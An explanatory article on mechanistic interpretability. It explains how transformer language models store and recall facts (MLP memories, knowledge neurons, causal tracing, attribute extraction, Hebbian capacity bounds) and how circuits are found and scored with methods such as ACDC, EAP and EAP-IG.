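# Knowledge circuits in pretrained transformers, and what circuit analysis shows about where facts and refusals are located

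## What is a circuit, and what could it mean for knowledge to be located in one?

A knowledge circuit is a small part of a language model's internal computation that researchers propose is sufficient for recalling a given fact or type of fact. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in a study of how GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA, two small open models, complete sentences such as "The official language of France is". Most earlier research had looked for facts inside single components, but this study examined which components pass information to which others as the model produces the answer.

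Saying that a fact is located in such a circuit can mean several different things, and an experiment that supports one of them may not support the others. Following the France prompt through a model helps show why.

### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The kind that generates text, the decoder-only transformer, takes a text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or word fragment from the model's fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 splits the France prompt into six tokens, one per word. The model looks up each token in an embedding table to get a vector for each position, which in GPT-2 medium contains 1,024 numbers.

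*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of what happens next. The vector at each position starts a *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The stream does no processing itself. Components "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector.

Each layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier positions to the current one. At the position of "is", a head computes a weight for that token and for every token before it, and then adds up what it reads at those positions in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of a head at position $i$ is

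$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the learned value and output matrices. Two further matrices, for queries and keys, determine the attention weights. Where a head reads from is therefore separate from what it copies. A head could put nearly all its weight on "France" and copy over only the part of that vector that encodes which country it is.

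The other component is the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without access to other positions. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe how this is commonly interpreted as a lookup. Each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in the stream, and when the pattern is present, the neuron adds the matching row of the second matrix to the stream. If one neuron detected "France" and its row pointed towards "French", the fact would be stored in those weights. Real neurons are seldom this specific, and many respond to several unrelated things.

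After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, the one for "is", by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The embedding of "is" contains nothing about France, so anything about France in the final vector must have arrived through attention, the only component that moves information between positions.

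### The model as a graph

Since every component adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{l,j} A_{l,j} + \sum_{l} M_l$$

Here $A_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $M_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix preserves the sum, so the logit for "French" also splits into one term per component. One head might raise the logit by two, an MLP might raise it by five, and another head might lower it by one. Layer normalisation complicates this split because it rescales the vector before each component and before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a fixed input this rescaling is close to multiplication by a constant, and most analyses treat it that way.

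The same sum holds partway up the model. The input to a head in layer 14 is the embedding plus the output of every head and MLP in the layers below. A researcher can alter each term in that sum separately, so it makes sense to draw each one as an edge in a graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the embedding and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later one. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges between them. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP, which makes 410 nodes and, at one edge per connected pair, about 81,000 edges.

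Most of these edges may carry nothing useful for a given prompt. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that the additive stream lets any later component "in principle" read what any earlier one wrote. Whether it does depends on how much the directions it reads from overlap with those the earlier component writes to.

A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges, proposed as the computation behind a behaviour. Anyone can pick out a subset, so the claim that it is responsible for the behaviour needs testing. Candidate circuits come from automated methods such as ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, and EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge. The graph that Yao and colleagues use is also coarse. Each node is an entire head or MLP with all token positions taken together, so an edge shows that something passes between two components but not what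 it is.

For facts, the behaviour studied is recall of a *knowledge triplet*, written $(s, r, o)$ for subject, relation and object, such as (France, official language, French). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and much later work, the prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the experimenters check whether the model predicts the object. The triplet is an abstraction, so an experiment tests only particular wordings of it.

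### Reading and changing the intermediate states

Much work on residual streams assumes that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space of possible vectors. The further a vector extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction to the vector pushes the output toward the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A well-known example of a concept direction is the refusal direction, along which prompts a chat model refuses differ from prompts it answers. The columns of the unembedding matrix are also directions, and the logit for "French" measures how far the final vector extends along the "French" column.

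The *logit lens* applies the same unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, say layer 10, as if the model had stopped there. It normalises the stream, multiplies it by the matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Yao and colleagues also do this with the outputs of single heads and MLPs, to see which tokens each one promotes.

The logit lens takes little compute and often gives sensible words, but the middle layers don't necessarily use the same directions as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's remedy is to train a separate conversion for each layer, which recovered sensible tokens from the earlier layers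 on the same text. The information was probably already there, in a form that the unembedding matrix could not decode. So if "French" doesn't show up in the logit lens at layer 10, that is weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

Finding out what the output depends on requires changing the computation, not just reading its internal states. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with something uninformative during a run and measures how much the probability of "French" falls. Ablating an edge makes this replacement only in the input to a single later component. The simplest replacement is zero, but activations are seldom zero in normal runs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a fall in performance may therefore reflect either the component's importance or the unusual input that later layers receive. Replacing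 the output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less, though the average can be unnatural too.

*Activation patching* avoids much of this by using a real value from another run. Suppose we run the model on "The official language of Italy is", save the output of one MLP, and insert it at the same point in a run on the France prompt. If the prediction changes from "French" to "Italian", that output carried information that distinguishes the two countries, and later layers used it.

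The direction of the swap matters. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish *noising*, which puts a value from an altered prompt into the normal run to see what behavior is lost, from *denoising*, which puts a value from the normal run into the altered one to see what behavior is restored. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, noising only one may leave the answer unchanged, while denoising only one may restore it.

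### Storage, carrying and dependence

To say that knowledge is located in part of a model can be a claim about *storage*, that the weights there encode the association between France and French whether or not the input mentions France. It can also be a claim about *carrying*, that in a particular run, the activations at a particular layer and position contain the information that the answer is French. Or it may be a claim about *dependence*, that the output would change if that part behaved differently. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, likens the difference between storage and carrying to the philosophical distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking of them, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment.

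*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) gives an example of a fact that is stored in the weights before it appears in the activations. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, so its weights, and any facts stored in them, are the same on every pass. In synthetic recall tasks, structure associated with the individual in the question was present in the activations from the first loop, but structure associated with the stored answer developed only afterwards.

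A model's output can depend on a circuit that doesn't store the relevant knowledge, and this case causes the most trouble for attempts to locate knowledge in circuits. The simplest example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it finds what followed the earlier B and copies it, so the model predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe ablation experiments in small attention-only models that confirm the causal role of these heads. But because C is copied from the prompt, the model's weights need not hold any association between B and C.

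Something similar can happen with stored facts. In Beckmann's idealised example, the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays". One head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the MLPs there combine the two names and retrieve "plays basketball" from their weights, and a second head copies that result to the last position. If the second head is ablated, the model can no longer answer. A dependence test would correctly identify that head as necessary, but the association is stored in the MLP weights, which the ablation leaves unchanged.

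Heads can also store facts, in their value and output matrices, so it takes an experiment to tell which is happening. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested this by transplanting weights between models. Their method relies on the fact that a model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" does not thereby learn the sentence with the names reversed. They fine-tuned one model on both orders, mostly with invented films, and another on only one order, so the second learned the form of the task but not the relation being tested. They then inserted parts of the first model into the second at the last token position.

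In Gemma and Llama 3, transplanting only the attention output matrix and the feed-forward (MLP) weights worked nearly as well as transplanting the MLP weights and the whole attention mechanism. The query, key and value matrices could come from a model that had never learned the relation. Recall still required attention suited to the task, so these matrices were necessary but did not hold the fact. Leaving out the output matrix hurt recall. Since that matrix is part of the attention heads, it is too simple even here to say that heads move information and MLPs store it. The result concerns facts learned in fine-tuning, and this way of recalling them at the last token was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

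To show that particular weights store a fact, an experimenter must change or transplant them and check whether the fact changes or moves with them while the model's other abilities stay the same. Activation patching cannot show this because, as Nief and colleagues point out, replacing an activation also overwrites everything that earlier layers contributed to it, so the experimenter cannot tell whether a component extracted the fact or passed it on. A successful edit alone is not enough either, because new weights in one layer may override a fact stored in another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that where activations carry a fact and where best to edit it are different questions.

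The evidence for a carrying claim is a successful readout, either by the logit lens or by a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A powerful probe can succeed by memorising its examples, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with one trained on random labels. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

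Showing that a model depends on a component requires ablation or patching, with controls, because damaging almost any heavily used component can lower the probability of the right answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) sets a stricter standard than a fall in performance. It searches for small sets of heads and neurons that are necessary for an answer, sufficient to restore it when their normal activations are patched into a run on a corrupted prompt, and specific to one fact in one kind of task. If ablating a component has no effect, the model may still normally use it, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss.

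Yao and colleagues build their circuits by ablating edges and keeping those whose removal lowers the probability of the right answer. This tests whether the answer depends on those edges. They also treat an accurate circuit as representing an area of the transformer's "knowledge storage", which is a claim about the weights that ablating edges cannot establish.

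## Where did earlier work say facts are stored?

Before the work on knowledge circuits, researchers usually said that a language model stores facts in its MLP layers. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and their computation resembles a lookup. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tried to make this account more precise, first by studying single neurons and later by tracing facts through the whole model. The later work found that attention heads matter more than the early accounts had suggested.

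### Memories and neurons in the MLP

The lookup comparison got its first detailed test from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out bias terms, they write an MLP as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position and $f$ is the nonlinear function. In this notation, the pattern that neuron $i$ detects is its *key* $k_i$, and the vector it adds to the residual stream is its *value* $v_i$. (Attention also has keys and values, but they are unrelated to these.)

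The researchers examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

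To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the output embedding matrix, much as the logit lens does, and took the top token. They compared it with the word that followed the passage that activated the corresponding key most strongly. The two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers and for almost none in the lower ten. The upper-layer rate is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but it is low for a table of stored answers. The layers also didn't usually retrieve a single entry. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value.

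These were memories of text patterns, and the study did not test facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took that step with BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each of the 36,864 MLP neurons at the blank by

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

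Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron is held at a fraction $\alpha$ of that value. The formula adds up the changes in this probability as the activation goes from zero to $\bar{w}$. If only that neuron changes, the exact integral equals the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

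A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording rather than the fact, so "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tested several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 *knowledge neurons* per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation changed it by less than 2% either way.

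Dai and colleagues found few neurons per fact partly because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five. Some of the neurons also seem to be tied to a relation rather than a particular fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When they tried to replace facts by altering the value vectors of these neurons, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases.

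In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. In BERT they found one neuron associated with "these" and "those" and another with "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words in general less likely, including words not used in the search. By the standards applied to facts, grammatical number was just as localised. Yet suppressing these neurons changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. Published results for facts were similarly weak. Edits to knowledge neurons in two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J, produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

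Niu and colleagues also noticed that suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely. That word is grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more common before a plural. They concluded that the neurons track which words tend to appear together, and that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The low success rates are good evidence against the idea that four or so neurons hold a fact. They are much weaker evidence about MLPs as a whole, since a fact spread over hundreds of neurons would also survive the loss of four. The point about word patterns is harder to settle. In Dai and colleagues' data, the sentences that most activated the Ireland neurons described Dublin as the capital, while those that activated them least mentioned both names without saying so, which suggests the neurons respond to more than the pairing of "Ireland" with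 "Dublin". But "capital" also often appears near both names, and a fill-in-the-blank test can't easily distinguish a model that knows the fact from one that has only learned to associate the three words. Niu and colleagues recommended studying the whole circuit, including attention, and Yao and colleagues set out to do this for facts in the same year.

### Following a fact through the layers

Knowledge neurons came from a model that sees the whole sentence at once, and the search covered only the position of the blank. GPT-style models read from left to right, so information about the subject has to travel to the end of the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced *causal tracing* to find out where along the way it matters. The method is a form of denoising, and it uses three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

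1. In the clean run, the experimenters save the state at every layer and position and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at a single layer and position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

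The *indirect effect* of a state $h$ is the probability it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{corrupted, with } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where restoring a state helps.

The researchers averaged these maps across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late-layer states at the last position recovered much of that, as expected. Surprisingly, restoring a single middle-layer state earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the subject, also helped. At layer 15, this recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's output at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

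A further experiment tested whether the MLPs process information or only pass it on. The experimenters restored a state at the subject token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so their influence must run through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention produced no comparable change.

From this the researchers proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add properties associated with it, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any given fact. Causal tracing alone could not establish the claim about storage, so they supported it by editing the weights of one MLP with a method called ROME. Later work by Hase and colleagues weakened that inference. Niu and colleagues questioned the traces themselves,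 because many individual facts don't show the clean separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site.

Causal tracing did not show how the model gets from a general description of the Space Needle to the one property the prompt asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the relation words cut the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers than the effect of blocking the relation words. They describe recall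 as a process with three stages.

In *subject enrichment*, the model adds many properties of the subject at the last subject token. It adds many because, when the relation follows the subject, that token has no information about which property will be needed. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at this token and checked how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share approached 50%. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share fell by about 88% when they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs, and by less than 30% when they zeroed attention outputs.

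In the next stage, *relation propagation*, attention moves information about the relation to the last position. Then, in *attribute extraction*, attention heads at the last position use that information to pick out the right property from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer's average rank in the subject representation was about 1,000, so attention wasn't just copying the subject's most prominent property.

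In this account, MLPs still store facts, but across earlier layers than causal tracing emphasised, and attention heads store some too. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the value and output matrices of at least one head could by themselves map one of the subject's tokens to the answer, ranking it in the top ten. The test is approximate because it feeds the head a raw embedding instead of the processed vector it normally receives. But the result agrees with the weight transplants by Nief and colleagues, in which recall suffered without the attention output matrix.

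### How the model selects the answer

If the subject vector already contains the answer, the step that extracts it might be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map per relation could stand in for it:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The input $s$ is the subject's vector at an intermediate layer, and the output should match the final vector from which the model predicts the object. The same $W_r$ and $b_r$ for "plays the instrument" should take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar". The researchers obtained $W_r$ by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect the model's final vector and averaging over eight examples. The constant $\beta$ corrects for the fact that this estimate tends to understate the size of the change.

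They tried 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects. It did much worse on the subject's raw embedding, which is further evidence that the early layers add something important. They also ran the map backwards to find a change to the Miles Davis vector that should make the model answer "guitar", and such changes did steer the output. For other relations, such as who runs a company, the model gave correct answers that the map couldn't reproduce. The information may be in the subject vector in some nonlinear form, or the model may retrieve it elsewhere.

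It is still unclear why some relations are easier to read linearly than others. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on LLaMA 3 and Qwen3 models and found that accuracy was related to a relation's specificity, measured by the range of objects it takes. But their probes identify which relation a text expresses, so the result may not apply to predicting the object.

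Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that a model can recall facts without the kind of head that attribute extraction suggests, one that selects the right property and ignores the others. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. For each component, they calculated how much its output directly raised or lowered the logit of each token. They also split each head's contribution by the position the head read from.

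"Summing Up the Facts" describes several kinds of contribution on a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". *Subject heads* read from "Colosseum" and promote tokens connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". *Relation heads* read from "country" and promote many countries, without favoring the correct one. *Mixed heads* do some of both, and the MLPs at the last position also promote many countries. "Italy" gets support from both the subject and the relation, so its combined score is the highest even if no single component ranks it first.

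Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that checks whether a number is divisible by six. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of six score above zero, although neither component alone detects divisibility by six.

Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". This is the most telling evidence that subject heads don't select the requested property. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance didn't fall on average, so these heads make little use of the subject.

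Circuit analysis can overlook relation heads if it measures recall by, for example, how far the logit for "Italy" exceeds the logit for "Spain". These heads raise both logits by similar amounts, so they would seem to contribute nothing, even though they help explain why the model names a country at all. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier circuit work on these grounds. They cite a well-known study that examined how GPT-2 chooses between two names but not how it determines that a name should come next.

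They did not measure how much each mechanism contributes to recall, and they describe their boundaries between types of head as somewhat arbitrary. For example, they count a head as a subject head if the subject tokens account for more than ten times as much of its contribution to the answer as the relation tokens do. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

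### Where the MLP account stands now

Researchers still use the general picture. Popovič and Färber describe a consensus in which information about the subject builds up at the subject's last token, attention carries relation information forward, and several mechanisms at different positions combine to retrieve the object. Researchers also still interpret MLPs as key-value memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and compares MLP memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into interpretable features.

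Studies of newer models make the location less definite. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models but reports that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that recalling most facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B requires several of the layers that process the subject, often with gaps between them. It also found that other sets of these layers can usually produce the same recall.

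The most recent theoretical work is about how many facts an MLP could hold. If a model has to store one of $V$ possible answers for each of $F$ subjects, there are $V^F$ possible assignments, so specifying one takes $F \log_2 V$ bits. For 1,000 facts and 1,000 possible answers, that is about 10,000 bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to $F \log V$.

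In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that trained language models seem to store facts at about this optimal rate, and that theories with one fact per neuron can't explain this. A neuron in GPT-2 medium has about 2,000 weights, so using a whole neuron for one fact would be very inefficient. Facts have to share neurons to reach the optimal rate, which would help explain why changing a few knowledge neurons so often fails to change the answer.

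They constructed an MLP that stores facts in this shared way, without training it:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx, \qquad B = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_{f(i)}\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

The matrices $A$ and $G$ are random, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each fact adds one term to $B$, built from a key vector $k_i for its subject and a vector $v_{f(i)}$ for its answer. If the input is $k_i$, the $i$th term produces a large multiple of $v_{f(i)}$. The other terms add interference, which is small if their keys have little in common with $k_i$. A memory that stores pairs by summing products like this is called Hebbian.

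Retrieval works if the right answer scores higher than every alternative. For vectors spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest gap between them is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ is the length of the vectors and $C$ is a constant. The gap stays positive if $md$, which is proportional to the number of parameters, grows in proportion to $F \log F$. That matches the optimal rate when the number of possible answers grows along with the number of facts. The result counts real-valued parameters; with limited numerical precision, the total number of bits rises by another logarithmic factor. Real embeddings cluster in some directions, and this adds further penalties.

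In a transformer, the MLP must also tolerate some error, because attention passes it an imperfect copy of the key. The researchers put their MLPs into a one-layer transformer that had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and return its value. The same growth rate held as long as the noise from attention stayed within a limit. They could change the facts by replacing the MLP with one that stored a different set, so the facts in this transformer were stored in the MLP.

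The construction proves that MLPs can store facts at the optimal rate, but not that pretrained models store them this way. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of a set of examples, after a correction for how its features overlap. But the proof works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so it doesn't show which facts a trained model has stored or whether it stores them in its MLPs rather than its attention heads. MLPs trained by gradient descent also used about six to ten times fewer parameters than the best version of the construction to store the same number of facts, so training produces a more compact arrangement that the theory doesn't yet describe.

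## How is a circuit found and scored?

The studies of MLPs and attention heads described the main steps of recall, but they mostly altered single components or whole layers. To find a circuit, researchers also have to test the connections between components. They first choose prompts that bring out the behaviour, a metric for it, and how finely to divide the model into nodes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, or connections between nodes, if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. Each edge can be in or out of the circuit, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subgraphs, so every search method has to take shortcuts.

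### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to automate tests that researchers had been doing by hand. It works backwards from the output:

1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the embedding last.
2. Take the next node, choose one of the edges leading into it, and replace the signal on that edge with an uninformative one.
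3. Run the model on the prompts and compare the result with the result before the change. If it is worse by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then go on to the next node.

The edges that survive form the circuit. To compare results, Conmy and colleagues mainly used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is the subgraph that remains so far, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

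$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Yao and colleagues built their knowledge circuits with the same software but a simpler score, which considers only the probability of the right answer:

$$S(e) = \log p_{\text{full}}(o \mid s, r) - \log p_{\text{ablated}}(o \mid s, r)$$

Suppose removing an edge lowers the probability of "French" from 0.60 to 0.59. The edge's score is $\log 0.60 - \log 0.59 \approx 0.017$. The edge stays in the circuit if the threshold is 0.01 and is removed if it is 0.02. Nothing about the model makes either threshold correct, so the size of a circuit depends partly on the researcher's choice.

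The threshold also limits only the loss from each removal, because ACDC compares each new subgraph with the previous one. A hundred losses of 0.017 would add up to 1.7, and the probability of "French" would drop from 0.60 to about 0.11. Researchers therefore have to test the finished circuit separately.

The score used by Yao and colleagues is also signed. If an edge normally lowers the probability of "French", removing it raises that probability and gives a negative score, so the edge is always removed. The resulting circuit therefore tends to keep edges that promote the answer and drop those that suppress it. KL divergence can detect both kinds because it responds to any change in the output. Even so, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the known suppressing heads in one GPT-2 circuit only at very low thresholds.

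Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC can remove the one it tests first without losing the answer, but it must then keep the other. Testing them in the opposite order would give a different circuit. The user chooses the order in which ACDC tests a node's incoming edges, and this order affected the results in one of the experiments.

ACDC did well on some tasks where researchers had already found a circuit by hand. One of these tasks used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and the earlier researchers had identified all 68. On other tasks, the results varied a lot with the metric and with the signal that replaced the removed edges.

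### What replaces the missing signal

Besides *zero ablation* and *mean ablation*, researchers use *resample ablation*, also called interchange ablation. Like activation patching, it takes the replacement signal from a run on a different prompt. Suppose one number in a signal averages 10 across many prompts, and is 10.4 for the France prompt and 9.7 for the same prompt about Italy. Zero ablation changes it by 10.4, mean ablation by 0.4 and resampling by 0.7. Most of what zero ablation removes here is unrelated to France, because it is common to all prompts.

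Resampling leaves in place the signal that the two prompts have in common. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because more interpretability projects had used it, but it can only detect differences between the prompts. If the replacement prompt is "The official language of Italy is", edges that carry information about "language" have nearly the same signal in both runs. Replacing one signal with the other changes little, so the search drops these edges even though the model needs them to answer with a language at all. The search would keep them if the replacement prompt used a different relation. A circuit found by resampling therefore explains the difference between a particular pair of prompts, while zero ablation finds more of the edges that the model needs for both.

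Zero ablation is sometimes the better choice. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC did poorly with resampling but recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, which doesn't require a second prompt.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC must run the model for each edge it tests. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took more than five hours on one H100 GPU for GPT-2 small and 200 examples. Edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), took 21 seconds in the same comparison.

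EAP estimates the effect of resampling an edge from the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as a signal changes. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the altered prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the measure $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. If the swap moves the signal by 0.5 in a direction along which $L$ rises by 2 per unit, the estimated effect is 1. This estimate is first-order, meaning it treats the rest of the network as linear.

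Scoring the edges this way takes little compute because the input of $v$ is a sum, so the same gradient applies to every edge leading into $v$. Two forward passes give all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each edge then takes one dot product. The user ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

EAP's estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues found that, on a task of completing Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Yet EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so ranking edges seems to require less accuracy than measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

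A more serious problem arises when the gradient is zero. For example, if an intervention moves $x$ from 2 to 0 in $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, the output falls from 1 to 0. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient and the estimated change are both zero. Something similar can happen in a language model if a signal is already stronger than it needs to be. EAP also can't use KL divergence, because the divergence between the unaltered model and itself is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero.

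Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along the whole path. Between 2 and 1 the gradient of $f$ is 0, and between 1 and 0 it is 1, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the movement of $-2$ gives $-1$, the true change. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP to get EAP-IG, which scores an edge by

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

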